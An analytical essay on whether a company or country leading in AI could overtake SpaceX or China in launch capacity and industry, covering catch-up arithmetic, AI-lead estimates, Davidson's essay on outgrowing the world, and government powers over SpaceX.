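High investment can still be wasted. China has spent enormous sums on empty flats and on factories that sell solar panels at a loss. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. Its argument is about AI accidents, but hiding a failing factory also wastes money. Better AI might help planners spot such mistakes, if their superiors were willing to hear about them. The solar spending did bring some benefit,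 since China ended up with most of the world's capacity to make panels even though the companies lost money.

A stronger reply is that a country behind in AI chips may have the bodies for millions of robots but not enough computing power to run them well. It could use weaker models on less efficient chips, which may be good enough for welding or moving boxes, and China has plenty of electricity to power them. But it would still have to make enough of those chips. A chip shortage could delay the second stage of an industrial explosion in China even if AI were already directing its human workers.

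America's allies offset much of its industrial deficit. Together with the European Union, Japan and South Korea, the United States accounts for about 40% of world manufacturing, compared with China's 28%. The group also includes ASML and many of the best makers of machine tools, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that democracies still have the energy, capital and industry to win. But it expects even gigawatt-scale data centre projects in Australia and France to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. An alliance must also satisfy many governments, each with its own factories to protect.

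Automation would remove part of China's advantage. Companies build factories in China partly because of its large, experienced industrial workforce. If robots replaced those workers, a country with few factory workers but plenty of energy and money could compete more easily. The United States would gain, and so might the oil-rich Gulf monarchies, which also grant permits quickly.

The argument therefore seems plausible but far from certain. It is strongest if China gets nearly equivalent AI within a year or two and can obtain enough chips, because its larger stock of machines would then be a major advantage. If the United States and its allies kept a large lead in both AI and chips, they could be the first to put robots to work on a large scale, and China's existing factories might not be enough to keep it from falling behind.

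### Why China's factories have not produced a launch lead

General manufacturing has clearly not decided who leads in space launch so far. The American satellites launched in 2025 had more than eight times the total mass of the Chinese ones, although China made far more steel, aluminium, batteries and solar panels.

Other countries show the same pattern. Germany and Japan manufacture much more than Russia, yet Russia launches more rockets than either. China still relies on foreign engines for its C919 airliner. Rockets and jet engines have to work under extreme heat and stress, and engineers improve them over many years of testing. A country can be excellent at mass-producing phones or cars without having this experience.

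Chinese industry does best when it makes a settled design in huge numbers. Suppliers compete, manufacturers learn from every batch and costs fall. Chinese rocket makers had little chance to do this, because China spread its launches over many types of rocket and had no constellation the size of Starlink to justify building more of any one type.

SpaceX needs less factory capacity because it reuses its boosters. A country with ten times its rival's metalworking capacity gains little from it if the rival needs only a tenth as many boosters.

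### Would factories matter more if demand grew a hundredfold?

The answer depends on how well SpaceX can reuse Starship. If launching 270,000 tonnes a year takes 2,700 flights and each Starship can fly 50 times, SpaceX would need to build only 54 vehicles a year, about one a week. It would need many more pads, tank farms and ground crews, but its rocket factory would still be small by car industry standards. In that case, China's general manufacturing lead would do little to help it build rockets faster than SpaceX.

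If upper stages turned out not to be worth reusing, every launch would need a new one. At SpaceX's average 2025 load of 13.5 tonnes, the world would need about 20,000 launches a year, so factories would have to build about 55 upper stages a day. Chinese factories excel at this kind of work, and the United States would struggle to match them without allied suppliers or robots of its own.

Payloads would need large-scale manufacturing in either case. A company that can build 130,000 satellites a year at low cost could do well even if it buys its launches, provided it can get them. China's car, battery and solar industries would be a good base for such a company, once Chinese rockets can carry the satellites. SpaceX is preparing to mass-produce satellites itself and told investors it would be "the first and only company" to make them on the scale of the car industry. It has a good record with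 Starlink, but Chinese carmakers have been working at that scale for years.

China still lacks a dependable reusable rocket, and without one, extra factories would mostly add to the number of satellites waiting for launch. LandSpace and the CASC subsidiary have each recovered a first stage. If one of them settles on a good design and flies it often, China's suppliers could help build a large fleet quickly, and the country's industrial base would then narrow the gap much faster than it has so far.

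## Whether an AI lead lasts long enough to overtake an industrial lead

A company or country that is ahead in AI but behind in launch has limited time to catch up, because its rivals will eventually have AI that is just as good. Its chances depend on how far behind it starts, how much faster its better AI lets it build rockets, and how many months pass before rivals can use equally good AI.

### The arithmetic of catching up

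Suppose the rival starts with R times the AI leader's launch capacity. The AI leader's capacity doubles every d_A months and the rival's every d_L months. After t months, the AI leader has doubled its capacity t/d_A times and the rival t/d_L times. Each extra doubling by the AI leader halves the ratio between them, so they draw level when it has made log₂(R) more doublings than the rival:

t = log₂(R) / (1/d_A − 1/d_L)

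SpaceX carried about 2,200 tonnes to orbit in 2025. If R = 20, a challenger would carry a twentieth of that, or 110 tonnes a year, which is about eight Falcon 9 launches with average loads. The challenger would need log₂(20), or about 4.3, extra doublings to match SpaceX.

| AI leader's capacity doubles every | Time to draw level if the rival's doubles every 36 months | Time to draw level if the rival's doubles every 12 months |
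|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 78 months | Never |
| 6 months | 31 months | 52 months |
| 3 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 1 month | 4.4 months | 4.7 months |

A challenger with one-twentieth of its rival's capacity needs six and a half years to catch up if its capacity doubles every year, which would be very fast for a rocket company, and the rival's doubles every three. Its AI lead would have to last that long too. If the rival instead gets equal AI after six months and grows just as fast from then on, the ratio between their capacities stops falling at that point. It would have fallen from 20 to about 5.6 if the challenger's capacity doubled every three months, to about 11 if it doubled every six months, and to about 16 if it doubled every year.

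After that, the ratio stays the same but the gap in tonnes grows. If the rival started with 2,000 tonnes a year and the challenger with 100, they would have about 2,245 and 400 after six months. A year later, with both doubling every three months, they would have about 35,900 and 6,400. The challenger would then carry far more than anyone does today, but still less than a fifth of what the rival carries.

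These inputs are illustrative. Almost nobody has estimated how long advanced AI would need to develop a particular physical technology, according to *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A doubling time of 36 months is probably too long for SpaceX, which could double its capacity within a year or two if Starship carries full loads every couple of weeks.

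The formula also leaves out several factors, some of which make catching up harder. The leading AI companies have no rockets, so R is infinite for them until their first one flies. If building that rocket takes two years even with excellent AI, a one-year lead ends before the company carries anything to orbit. Capacity also grows in jumps, when a new pad or factory opens, and extra capacity is useless without payloads.

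On the other hand, a challenger's doubling time could shorten as it learns, and it might skip a generation of rockets instead of copying the industrial leader's current ones. But the leader's AI would probably improve gradually instead of catching up on a single day. That would speed up the leader's growth before the AI lead ended, so the examples above are slightly too favorable to the challenger.

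### How long AI leads have lasted

The best-measured AI lead is the United States' lead over China. Researchers usually measure it by how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

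In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which briefly made the lead look much shorter. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of models' written answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Opus 4.8 was only 49 days old at the time. But the blogger scaling01 argued in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such results overstated how far Kimi had caught up. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this view for cybersecurity tasks, on which the two institutes found Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models.

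Later figures seem to contradict each other even more. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that two months later the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi ranked twelfth, but it had ranked fourth until Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and harder reasoning problems.

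Much of that drop therefore came from the new tests. But they are probably a better guide for rockets, because developing an engine is more like a long engineering task than like answering a question.

The gap could be widening for other reasons too. In a late November analysis, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that the lag could be up to nine months. He the attributed it to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Chinese developers also have much less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). 祁 suspects that American companies are also pulling ahead because they use AI to do more of their AI research.

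Four to 14 months seems a reasonable estimate of the American lead over China in frontier AI. The next table shows how much of a 20-fold launch gap would remain after leads of different lengths if the rival's launch capacity doubled every 36 months during that time.

| AI leader's capacity doubles every | Ratio left after a 4-month lead | After a 7-month lead | After a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
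| 12 months | 17.1 | 15.3 | 11.7 |
| 6 months | 13.6 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 months | 8.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 month | 1.4 | Overtaken | Overtaken |

To catch up within the average AI lead of seven months, the AI leader would have to double its launch capacity about every six or seven weeks. If its capacity doubled in a year, which is roughly the doubling time that Binder, and also Davidson and Hadshar, estimate for a fully automated economy, its rival would still have more than 11 times as much capacity at the end of even the longest AI lead on record.

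### A company's lead is shorter than a country's

An AI company trying to overtake SpaceX cannot count on a seven-month lead, because SpaceX does not have to rely on Chinese models. The challenger's lead lasts only while its AI is better than any SpaceX's engineers can get. If it sells its best model to everyone, it has no lead. If it refuses to sell to SpaceX, SpaceX could turn to another developer, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have models of similar ability. On the index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's and Google's best models both scored 62.

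If all three refused, SpaceX could still use its own Grok models or download an open-weight one. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A refusal by every leading American developer would therefore delay SpaceX by several months at most, unless those developers had much better unreleased models.

The main reason to doubt this estimate is that a developer could be a year ahead with an unreleased model without outsiders noticing. But the developer couldn't sell that model while keeping it secret, and engineers, suppliers and regulators would have to know about any rocket the developer was building.

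### Faster progress at Anthropic

An AI lead could become much larger if the best AI speeds up its own developer's research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published evidence for such a speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

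METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

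The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Well-specified tasks are also easier for AI than most of the work of building a rocket.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead and improves its AI twice as fast as a rival who keeps to the old pace. A year later, the rival would need 18 more months to reach the level the leader had already reached. If the leader were only 1.4 times as fast, the rival would need about 11 months. An AI lead that grew like this for a few years could last long enough for the leader to build rockets.

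But METR studied only one developer, and the others use AI in their research too. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, a rival that used to need six months to catch up would need only three. A rocket company would then have less time to use its better AI before others had something as good. Each month of the lead would be more valuable for research, but the concrete for a launch pad would still take as long to set.

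METR's assessment also gives an example of a leader trying to slow diffusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An AI leader can protect its research methods this way and still sell the resulting model to every rocket company.

### If growth keeps speeding up

In the overtaking formula, each side has a fixed doubling time. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got bigger.

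National economies have doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history. When two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times as large. Once AI and robots can do nearly all the work, however, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output and therefore still more workers. Davidson illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y is the size of the economy, Y₀ its size at the start and k a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts out twice the size of another. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by only about 80%, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. The equation eventually gives an infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

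If k is the same for everyone, this kind of growth favours the largest economy, whoever has the best AI. An AI leader with an economy a twentieth the size of its rival's would grow at a faster rate only if better AI made its k more than 20 times the rival's. Accelerating growth therefore makes existing factories a bigger advantage, unless the AI lead is enormous.

Davidson examines several objections to the idea that the leader could outgrow everyone else. One is that the other countries could form a larger trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other three quarters traded with one another, they would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half the world's output to begin with. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there. During the industrial revolution, Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose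 about eightfold, and a similar rise would take the American share of world output to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, so one that stopped trading would have to learn to make things like ASML's chipmaking machines for itself. But if its economy grew fast enough, it could recover quickly. Suppose stopping trade cut its output to a third of the old level. Output would recover in about 19 months if the economy then doubled every year, and in less than seven weeks if it doubled every month. The country could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

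Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because followers can copy technology that the leader had to invent. OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how its results improved with more computing. Followers can also buy access to a leading model and train their own models on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely involve a group of allies extending today's controls on AI chips.

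The last objection is that an alliance that leaves others behind sets a precedent for its own members to split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world's output. If any 51 of them can join forces and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, the 51 might never join forces. This seems the weakest objection because, as Davidson notes, a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country's government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

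### Taking resources that nobody owns

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the others by seizing unclaimed resources in space, above all the sunlight that misses the Earth. That would make a temporary lead on Earth permanent, because even a rival that caught up in technology would find most of the solar system's energy already taken.

He leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 90% of these resources. It might get only 60%, particularly if other countries saw the danger and raced to claim their own share. Its share might be far larger if the first country to arrive could occupy the best places or grow so fast that no other country had time to start.

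Judging by current launches, a country's share of space activity can differ greatly from its share of the world economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, but American satellites make up 85% of the satellite mass launched so far in 2026. An advantage in one key technology can evidently multiply a country's share. But China is still free to launch satellites, and a satellite in orbit does not stop anyone else from using sunlight.

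Seizing resources in space takes rockets, so this argument assumes that an AI lead has already become a launch lead. The first equipment has to come from Earth, and whoever can launch the most can build the first factories in space. If those factories could then build more of themselves from lunar or asteroid material, a small difference in arrival time might matter a lot. If they doubled in number every year, a builder who arrived two years earlier would have four times as much industry as the second, and if they doubled every month, about 17 million times as much, until the first builder ran out of room or material.

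### Could one company outgrow the world?

Davidson also considers a single AI company. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, for example by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before its monopoly ended.

Suppose the company gets hold of $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before others match its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches

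$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which exceeds the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. With a one-year doubling time, which is Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI, nine months turns $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion. At that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years, even if the rest of the world built nothing.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that an initial doubling time of 2.4 months, rather than one, would be enough if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the capital stock. Davidson later came to find the company case more plausible. In his revised view, the company's available time should be counted from when AI stops improving rapidly through software research alone, since rivals would have worse AI until then. The company would therefore have better AI and more time to experiment with robots.

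In the scenario Davidson now considers most plausible, a company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital, which doubles in about one month at first and then faster. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the capital would grow to $16 trillion in six months, only 4% of the world's $400 trillion. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company would pass $400 trillion after about five and a half months. Davidson would still bet against the company succeeding. Neither result deserves much confidence, because such a small change in the assumptions turns failure into success.

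The deadline is so tight because manufacturers learn from experience. If rivals get equal AI while they still own more factories, they will build more machines in the next doubling than the company has ever built, so they will learn more, lower their costs further and grow faster. Similarly, if a challenger in rockets had narrowed SpaceX's advantage from 20-fold to 5.6-fold, the gap might widen again because SpaceX would be getting several times as much flight experience. Smarter AI could weaken this effect by helping the challenger learn more from each flight, but only while its AI was still better than SpaceX's.

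### Would secrets still spread?

One commenter on Forethought's essay argued that technology would spread far too slowly for followers to keep up, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. A rival's engineers would still need months to understand a new machine and learn to build it, and by then it would be obsolete.

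The commenter also expected fewer leaks. If AI systems in a data centre did all the important research, few or no people would know the secrets, so spies would have almost nobody to recruit. Better AI would also defend the leader's computers against hackers.

Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but he thought followers learned much more from products and publications. He also expected them to have good AI of their own. He argued that if AI makes inventing a hundred times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much, because the copier starts with more clues. The commenter replied that this works only if both sides have similar AI, because during very rapid progress, an AI system six months behind might be almost useless in comparison. Davidson conceded that such a gap could be like the leader having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast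 and much better.

His stronger counterargument is that the AI leader would want to sell its services abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so AI companies could earn far more by working with those abroad, and foreign factories would make many of the new robots. The commenter accepted that this trade would happen but thought the leader would keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best.

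They also disagreed about how much bargaining power existing manufacturers would have. Davidson argued that a company like ASML could refuse a poor offer from the AI leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter thought the leader could hire away ASML's staff, buy the company or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson answered that even with those suppliers, the leader would need many months to replace what ASML had built up over years.

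SpaceX is in a similar position to ASML. It has the launch pads, the boosters and the people who know how to fly them, so an AI company that wants to move quickly into space needs SpaceX more than SpaceX needs any particular AI company. SpaceX can wait six months for other AI companies to catch up with the leader, because its own closest rival landed an orbital booster almost ten years after it did.

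The claim that six months could equal 50 years also assumes that physical work speeds up as much as thinking does. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a rocket programme that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If AI speeds up 40% of the schedule, six months of work with better AI equals at most ten months of ordinary development. If it speeds up 90%, the limit is five years. For six months to equal 50 years, AI would have to speed up more than 99% of the schedule, including construction and flight tests.

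With very advanced robots, an AI leader could conceivably overtake an industrial leader. The commenter put the chance that highly advanced AI could design and build molecule-sized machines within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. Anyone who could build such machines that quickly would have little need for today's rocket factories. But AI has so far done nothing close to this in rocketry, and METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic is for work done almost entirely on computers.

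The answer therefore seems to depend mainly on how fast physical industry grows. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the country leading in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage. If the explosion takes many years, followers get equally good AI before most of the growth happens.

### Which values favour which candidate

The AI leader overtakes its rival if its AI lead lasts longer than the catching-up time t. If it starts with a twentieth of the rival's capacity, and the rival's capacity doubles every 36 months, it needs a doubling time of about 1.3 months to catch up within a six-month lead, 2.6 months within a one-year lead, and just under five months within a two-year lead. A smaller starting gap would make this much easier. If the AI leader started with half the rival's capacity and doubled it every six months, it would catch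 up in about seven months.

No AI company has close to half of SpaceX's launch capacity, and none could reach half through acquisitions. It would have to buy every other launcher in the world, which together carried about half as much as SpaceX in the second quarter of 2026. Even then, it would start with R = 2.

The launch leader stays ahead if it gets equally capable AI before the challenger catches up. With R = 20, this happens in every case where the AI lead lasts 14 months or less and the challenger's capacity takes six months or more to double. It also happens whenever the launch leader grows as fast as the challenger, which a dependable Starship would make more likely. These cases seem closest to present conditions. Anyone who favors the AI leader has to expect either AI leads much longer than any so far or factories that multiply within weeks.

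The country with more energy and factories does best when AI spreads quickly and growth lasts for years. China is currently behind in launch, since the American satellites launched in 2026 have 8.4 times the total mass of the Chinese ones. Suppose China perfected a reusable rocket, and its larger industry let it double its launch capacity every six months while America's doubled every twelve. By the same formula, China would catch up in about 37 months. If China's capacity doubled every nine months instead, catching up would take more than nine years.

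China would not need to lead in AI to match US launch capacity, but its AI would have to be good enough to run its factories. If it got such AI seven months after the United States, and its launch capacity doubled only every 36 months until then, it would catch up after about four years instead of three. The lag in AI would therefore slow China down but would not be decisive.

The delay would be decisive if American capacity doubled every month during those seven months, because the ratio of American to Chinese capacity would grow from 8.4 to more than 900 before China could start growing at the same pace. Even then, the winner would be a country that already led in both launch and AI, and an American AI company without rockets would still have to overtake SpaceX.

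## How governments can override a company's lead

A company that turned an AI lead into a launch lead would still need a government's permission to use it. The US government has many ways to stop a rocket or AI company, or to have its own orders filled first, but few ways to replace one, as became obvious in 2025 when President Donald Trump fell out with Elon Musk.

### What a government can stop, and how fast

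The table lists the main powers the United States has over launch and AI companies. The times are rough because they depend on whether a company cooperates, delays or goes to court.

| Power | What it can stop or redirect | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and re-entry licences | Any launch by an American company | At once after an accident, months for a new licence |
| Radio spectrum and orbital filings | New satellites, or service in one country | Months or years for new permission, days for an order to stop |
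| Launch sites on military land | Many flights from Florida and California | At once |
| Procurement | Government contracts | Weeks to cancel, years to find another supplier |
| Export controls | Sales of rockets, chips and designs abroad | Days after the government publishes a rule |
| Merger review | A large company's purchase of another | A month at least, often a year |
| Emergency production powers | The order in which companies serve customers | Days or weeks, but years for new capacity |

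After an accident, a rocket may not fly again until the FAA is satisfied that the public is safe. The government can also refuse a launch that would harm national security or foreign policy. Smaller decisions can matter as much as a ban. In June 2026 SpaceX told investors that FAA rules did not let Starship return from orbit to its launch site without a waiver. SpaceX presumably had one for its catch in November. If the FAA refused further waivers, SpaceX could still launch Starship but could not catch the upper stage at the pad and quickly fly it again.

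Radio permissions usually take longer. SpaceX announced in September 2025 that it would buy frequencies from the satellite company EchoStar. The FCC approved the deal eight months later, but SpaceX does not expect to complete it until November 2027. It will then need other countries' approval to use the frequencies there. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, coordinates frequencies between countries and generally gives priority to whoever filed first. This system can also protect a leader. *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper by Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), points out that Starlink is taking up orbits and frequencies that later entrants would need.

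Foreign governments have some power too. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets because of alleged offences by the social network X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. Even without the power to ground Falcon 9 rockets, Brazil could hurt Starlink, which pays for many of their flights.

The US military also owns much of the land SpaceX launches from. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Vandenberg Launches the Falcon 9 Starlink 11-25 Mission* (2025) records the California base's 66th launch of the year, in early December. According to Parameter, SpaceX has permission for up to 76 Starship launches a year from a military-controlled site next to Cape Canaveral, about half of all the Starship launches that regulators have approved. Losing the military's sites would slow Starship launches but not stop them, because SpaceX has its own site in Texas.

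The government can use its contracts to keep a second supplier in business. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned seven missions to SpaceX for $845.8 million and two to ULA for $427.6 million, according to Space Systems Command (2025). The average is $121 million a mission for SpaceX and $214 million for ULA. The missions differ, so these averages are only roughly comparable, but the government seems willing to pay a lot to have a choice of rockets. It still expects to give SpaceX 28 of about 54 missions in the most demanding part of its launch programme, according to U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command Awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3*.

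Export controls treat rockets much like missiles. An American company needs permission to sell a rocket abroad, or even to share certain designs with a foreign engineer. These rules slow the spread of rocket technology, but they also limit whom a rocket company can hire.

US competition authorities could delay a merger between an AI leader and a launch leader, or attach conditions to it. Companies must notify them of a large merger and usually wait 30 days before completing it, and an investigation can add many months. SpaceX warns investors that its position in launch could attract extra scrutiny under competition law. The authorities could approve a merger on condition that SpaceX sell launches to competitors on fair terms. They would find it much harder to undo a lead that a company had built by itself.

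In an emergency, a president can require companies to fill government orders first, mainly under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. SpaceX launches every two or three days, so a president could use this power to move spy satellites onto rockets meant for Starlink within weeks. This power would not repair Blue Origin's launch pad or make a new rocket work.

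### What the Outer Space Treaty adds

A company remains under government control in space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major space powers, makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise their activities. An American company needs an American licence even when it launches from abroad. If it moved its headquarters to another country, that country's government would have to supervise it.

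Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to claim territory in space, whether by declaring sovereignty or occupying it. The United States could not annex a lunar crater even if an American company got there first, but it is disputed whether the company could keep what it dug up. A 2015 American law lets US citizens sell resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement that 67 countries had signed by mid-2026, state that extraction is not a claim to territory. China and Russia are not bound by the accords and promote a rival framework for the Moon.

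A company might control a place without anyone claiming it. The accords allow "safety zones" around equipment, and several countries want the same few polar sites where ice is likely. Marcuzzi and Terzi ask who would decide the size of these zones and what would happen if another company entered one. The treaty provides no court or police force to settle such a dispute. Marcuzzi and Terzi also argue that the similar treaty for Antarctica has lasted because nobody has found a way to make much money there. If so, a profitable mine on the Moon would strain the space treaty far more than anything has so far.

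The treaty therefore requires Washington to control American companies, but it gives other countries little recourse if Washington does not.

### The 2025 dispute between Trump and Musk

On 5 June 2025 Trump threatened to cut the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts and supplies to the International Space Station. *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that no other American company could take crews there, because Boeing's Starliner capsule was grounded after a troubled test flight. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia's Soyuz.

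Musk withdrew the threat about five hours later, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*. Another X user had advised both men to cool off for a couple of days, and Musk agreed.

The government took longer to back down. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025) reports that on 9 June an official asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing each SpaceX contract's value and any possible replacement. Four people told Reuters that the White House wanted to be ready to retaliate, according to GDN Online, which valued the contracts at about $22 billion. By July, officials had concluded that most of the contracts were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cut, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat*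 (2025).

Neither side carried out its threat, and relations later recovered. During the dispute, the Pentagon had considered giving SpaceX a smaller role in a planned missile defence system. In 2026 the Space Force awarded the company $4.16 billion to build satellites for that system and another $2.29 billion for a communications network, according to Feedbagel's *SpaceX secures $6.45 billion in Space Force contracts ahead of upcoming IPO*. By May, Musk was travelling to China with Trump in a business delegation, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

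The review's conclusion is understandable because SpaceX flew 11 of the government's 12 medium and heavy national security missions that year. The government's options have hardly improved since. Blue Origin's New Glenn was halfway through the four flights it needed to qualify for such missions in December 2025, according to Spaceflight Now's *Assured Access to Space* (2026), but both New Glenn and ULA's Vulcan were grounded for much of 2026.

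SpaceX has become less dependent on government money. Federal agencies supplied about a fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), or roughly $3.7 billion. At the same annual rate, they would have supplied only about 6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, because renting computing to AI companies had made the total much larger. The new military contracts will raise that share somewhat. Still, AI revenue has made losing government contracts less of a threat to SpaceX, and its AI customers could make it easier to refuse government work.

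### Is SpaceX a new East India Company?

Marcuzzi and Terzi see a precedent in the European companies that dominated trade with Asia from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century. England's East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter for trade and ended up governing much of India. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX's share of the mass launched to orbit with each trading company's share of shipping in its most dominant decade. The Bennett School of Public Policy gives the figures.

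| Company | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1570s | 100% |
| SpaceX | 2025 | About 75% |
| Dutch | 1710s | 72% |
| English | 1820s | About 72% |
| French | 1750s | 19% |

For the Portuguese, Dutch and French companies, the figures are shares of the tonnage that sailed from Europe round the Cape of Good Hope. The English figure is an upper limit because it covers all British trade with Asia, and the East India Company had lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. Tonnage on the Cape route also excludes the large trade that Asian merchants carried in their own ships. The numbers are good evidence that SpaceX's dominance is historically unusual, but they cannot show that SpaceX will gain the same kind of power.

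Marcuzzi and Terzi draw on the political scientist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the rules and systems others must act within. They see this power in SpaceX's control of access to orbit, its flight data, its military satellites and its ability to attract capital. They argue that rivalry between states makes such a company hard to restrain. Britain hesitated to weaken its trading company while France and the Netherlands had their own, and Washington has little reason to weaken SpaceX while the United States is racing China to the Moon.

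That argument is persuasive, and the contract review supports it. But rivalry can also push a government to intervene. If SpaceX refused to launch a military satellite during a crisis with China, the same fear of falling behind would give the government a reason to force the company to launch it.

The comparison between SpaceX and the East India Company is weakest on physical power. The East India Company's charter allowed it to wage war, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000 soldiers. It also collected taxes in Bengal, which gave it an income that did not depend on customers. SpaceX has no soldiers or subjects, and its customers can leave. In *SpaceX Is the New East India Company*, Terzi and Marcuzzi (2026) accept that SpaceX is not about to rule foreigners, but they think companies can gain power in the same way without ruling anyone.

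Distance made the East India Company harder for London to take back control of than SpaceX would be for a government today. A letter from London took months to reach India, where the company's soldiers were. SpaceX's factories, launch pads and managers are mostly in Texas, Florida and California, where courts and police can reach them the same day. But SpaceX would be harder to run after a takeover. When the British took over the company's territory in 1858, they could run it with officials and soldiers. A government that seized SpaceX would need thousands of engineers to stay, and many could easily find other jobs.

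Marcuzzi and Terzi propose five remedies, chosen to reduce the government's dependence without making SpaceX less competitive:

- write conditions on competition and access to data into government contracts
- keep other launch companies in business, even at a higher price
- put a government representative on the board
- buy a minority stake in the company, as Washington did with the chipmaker Intel
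- coordinate launch purchases with countries that have signed the Artemis Accords

Keeping a second launch company in business looks the most useful, because every other threat is more credible when the government can buy launches elsewhere. But it is slow, as the failures of New Glenn and Vulcan show. Contract conditions will have less effect as the government's share of SpaceX's revenue falls. A board member could warn the government of trouble but could not stop it alone. An ordinary minority stake would also achieve little, because Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, according to PolicyRisk. The government would need special rights, such as a veto over the sale of launch sites or a guaranteed number of flights.

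### Does China's system make conversion easier?

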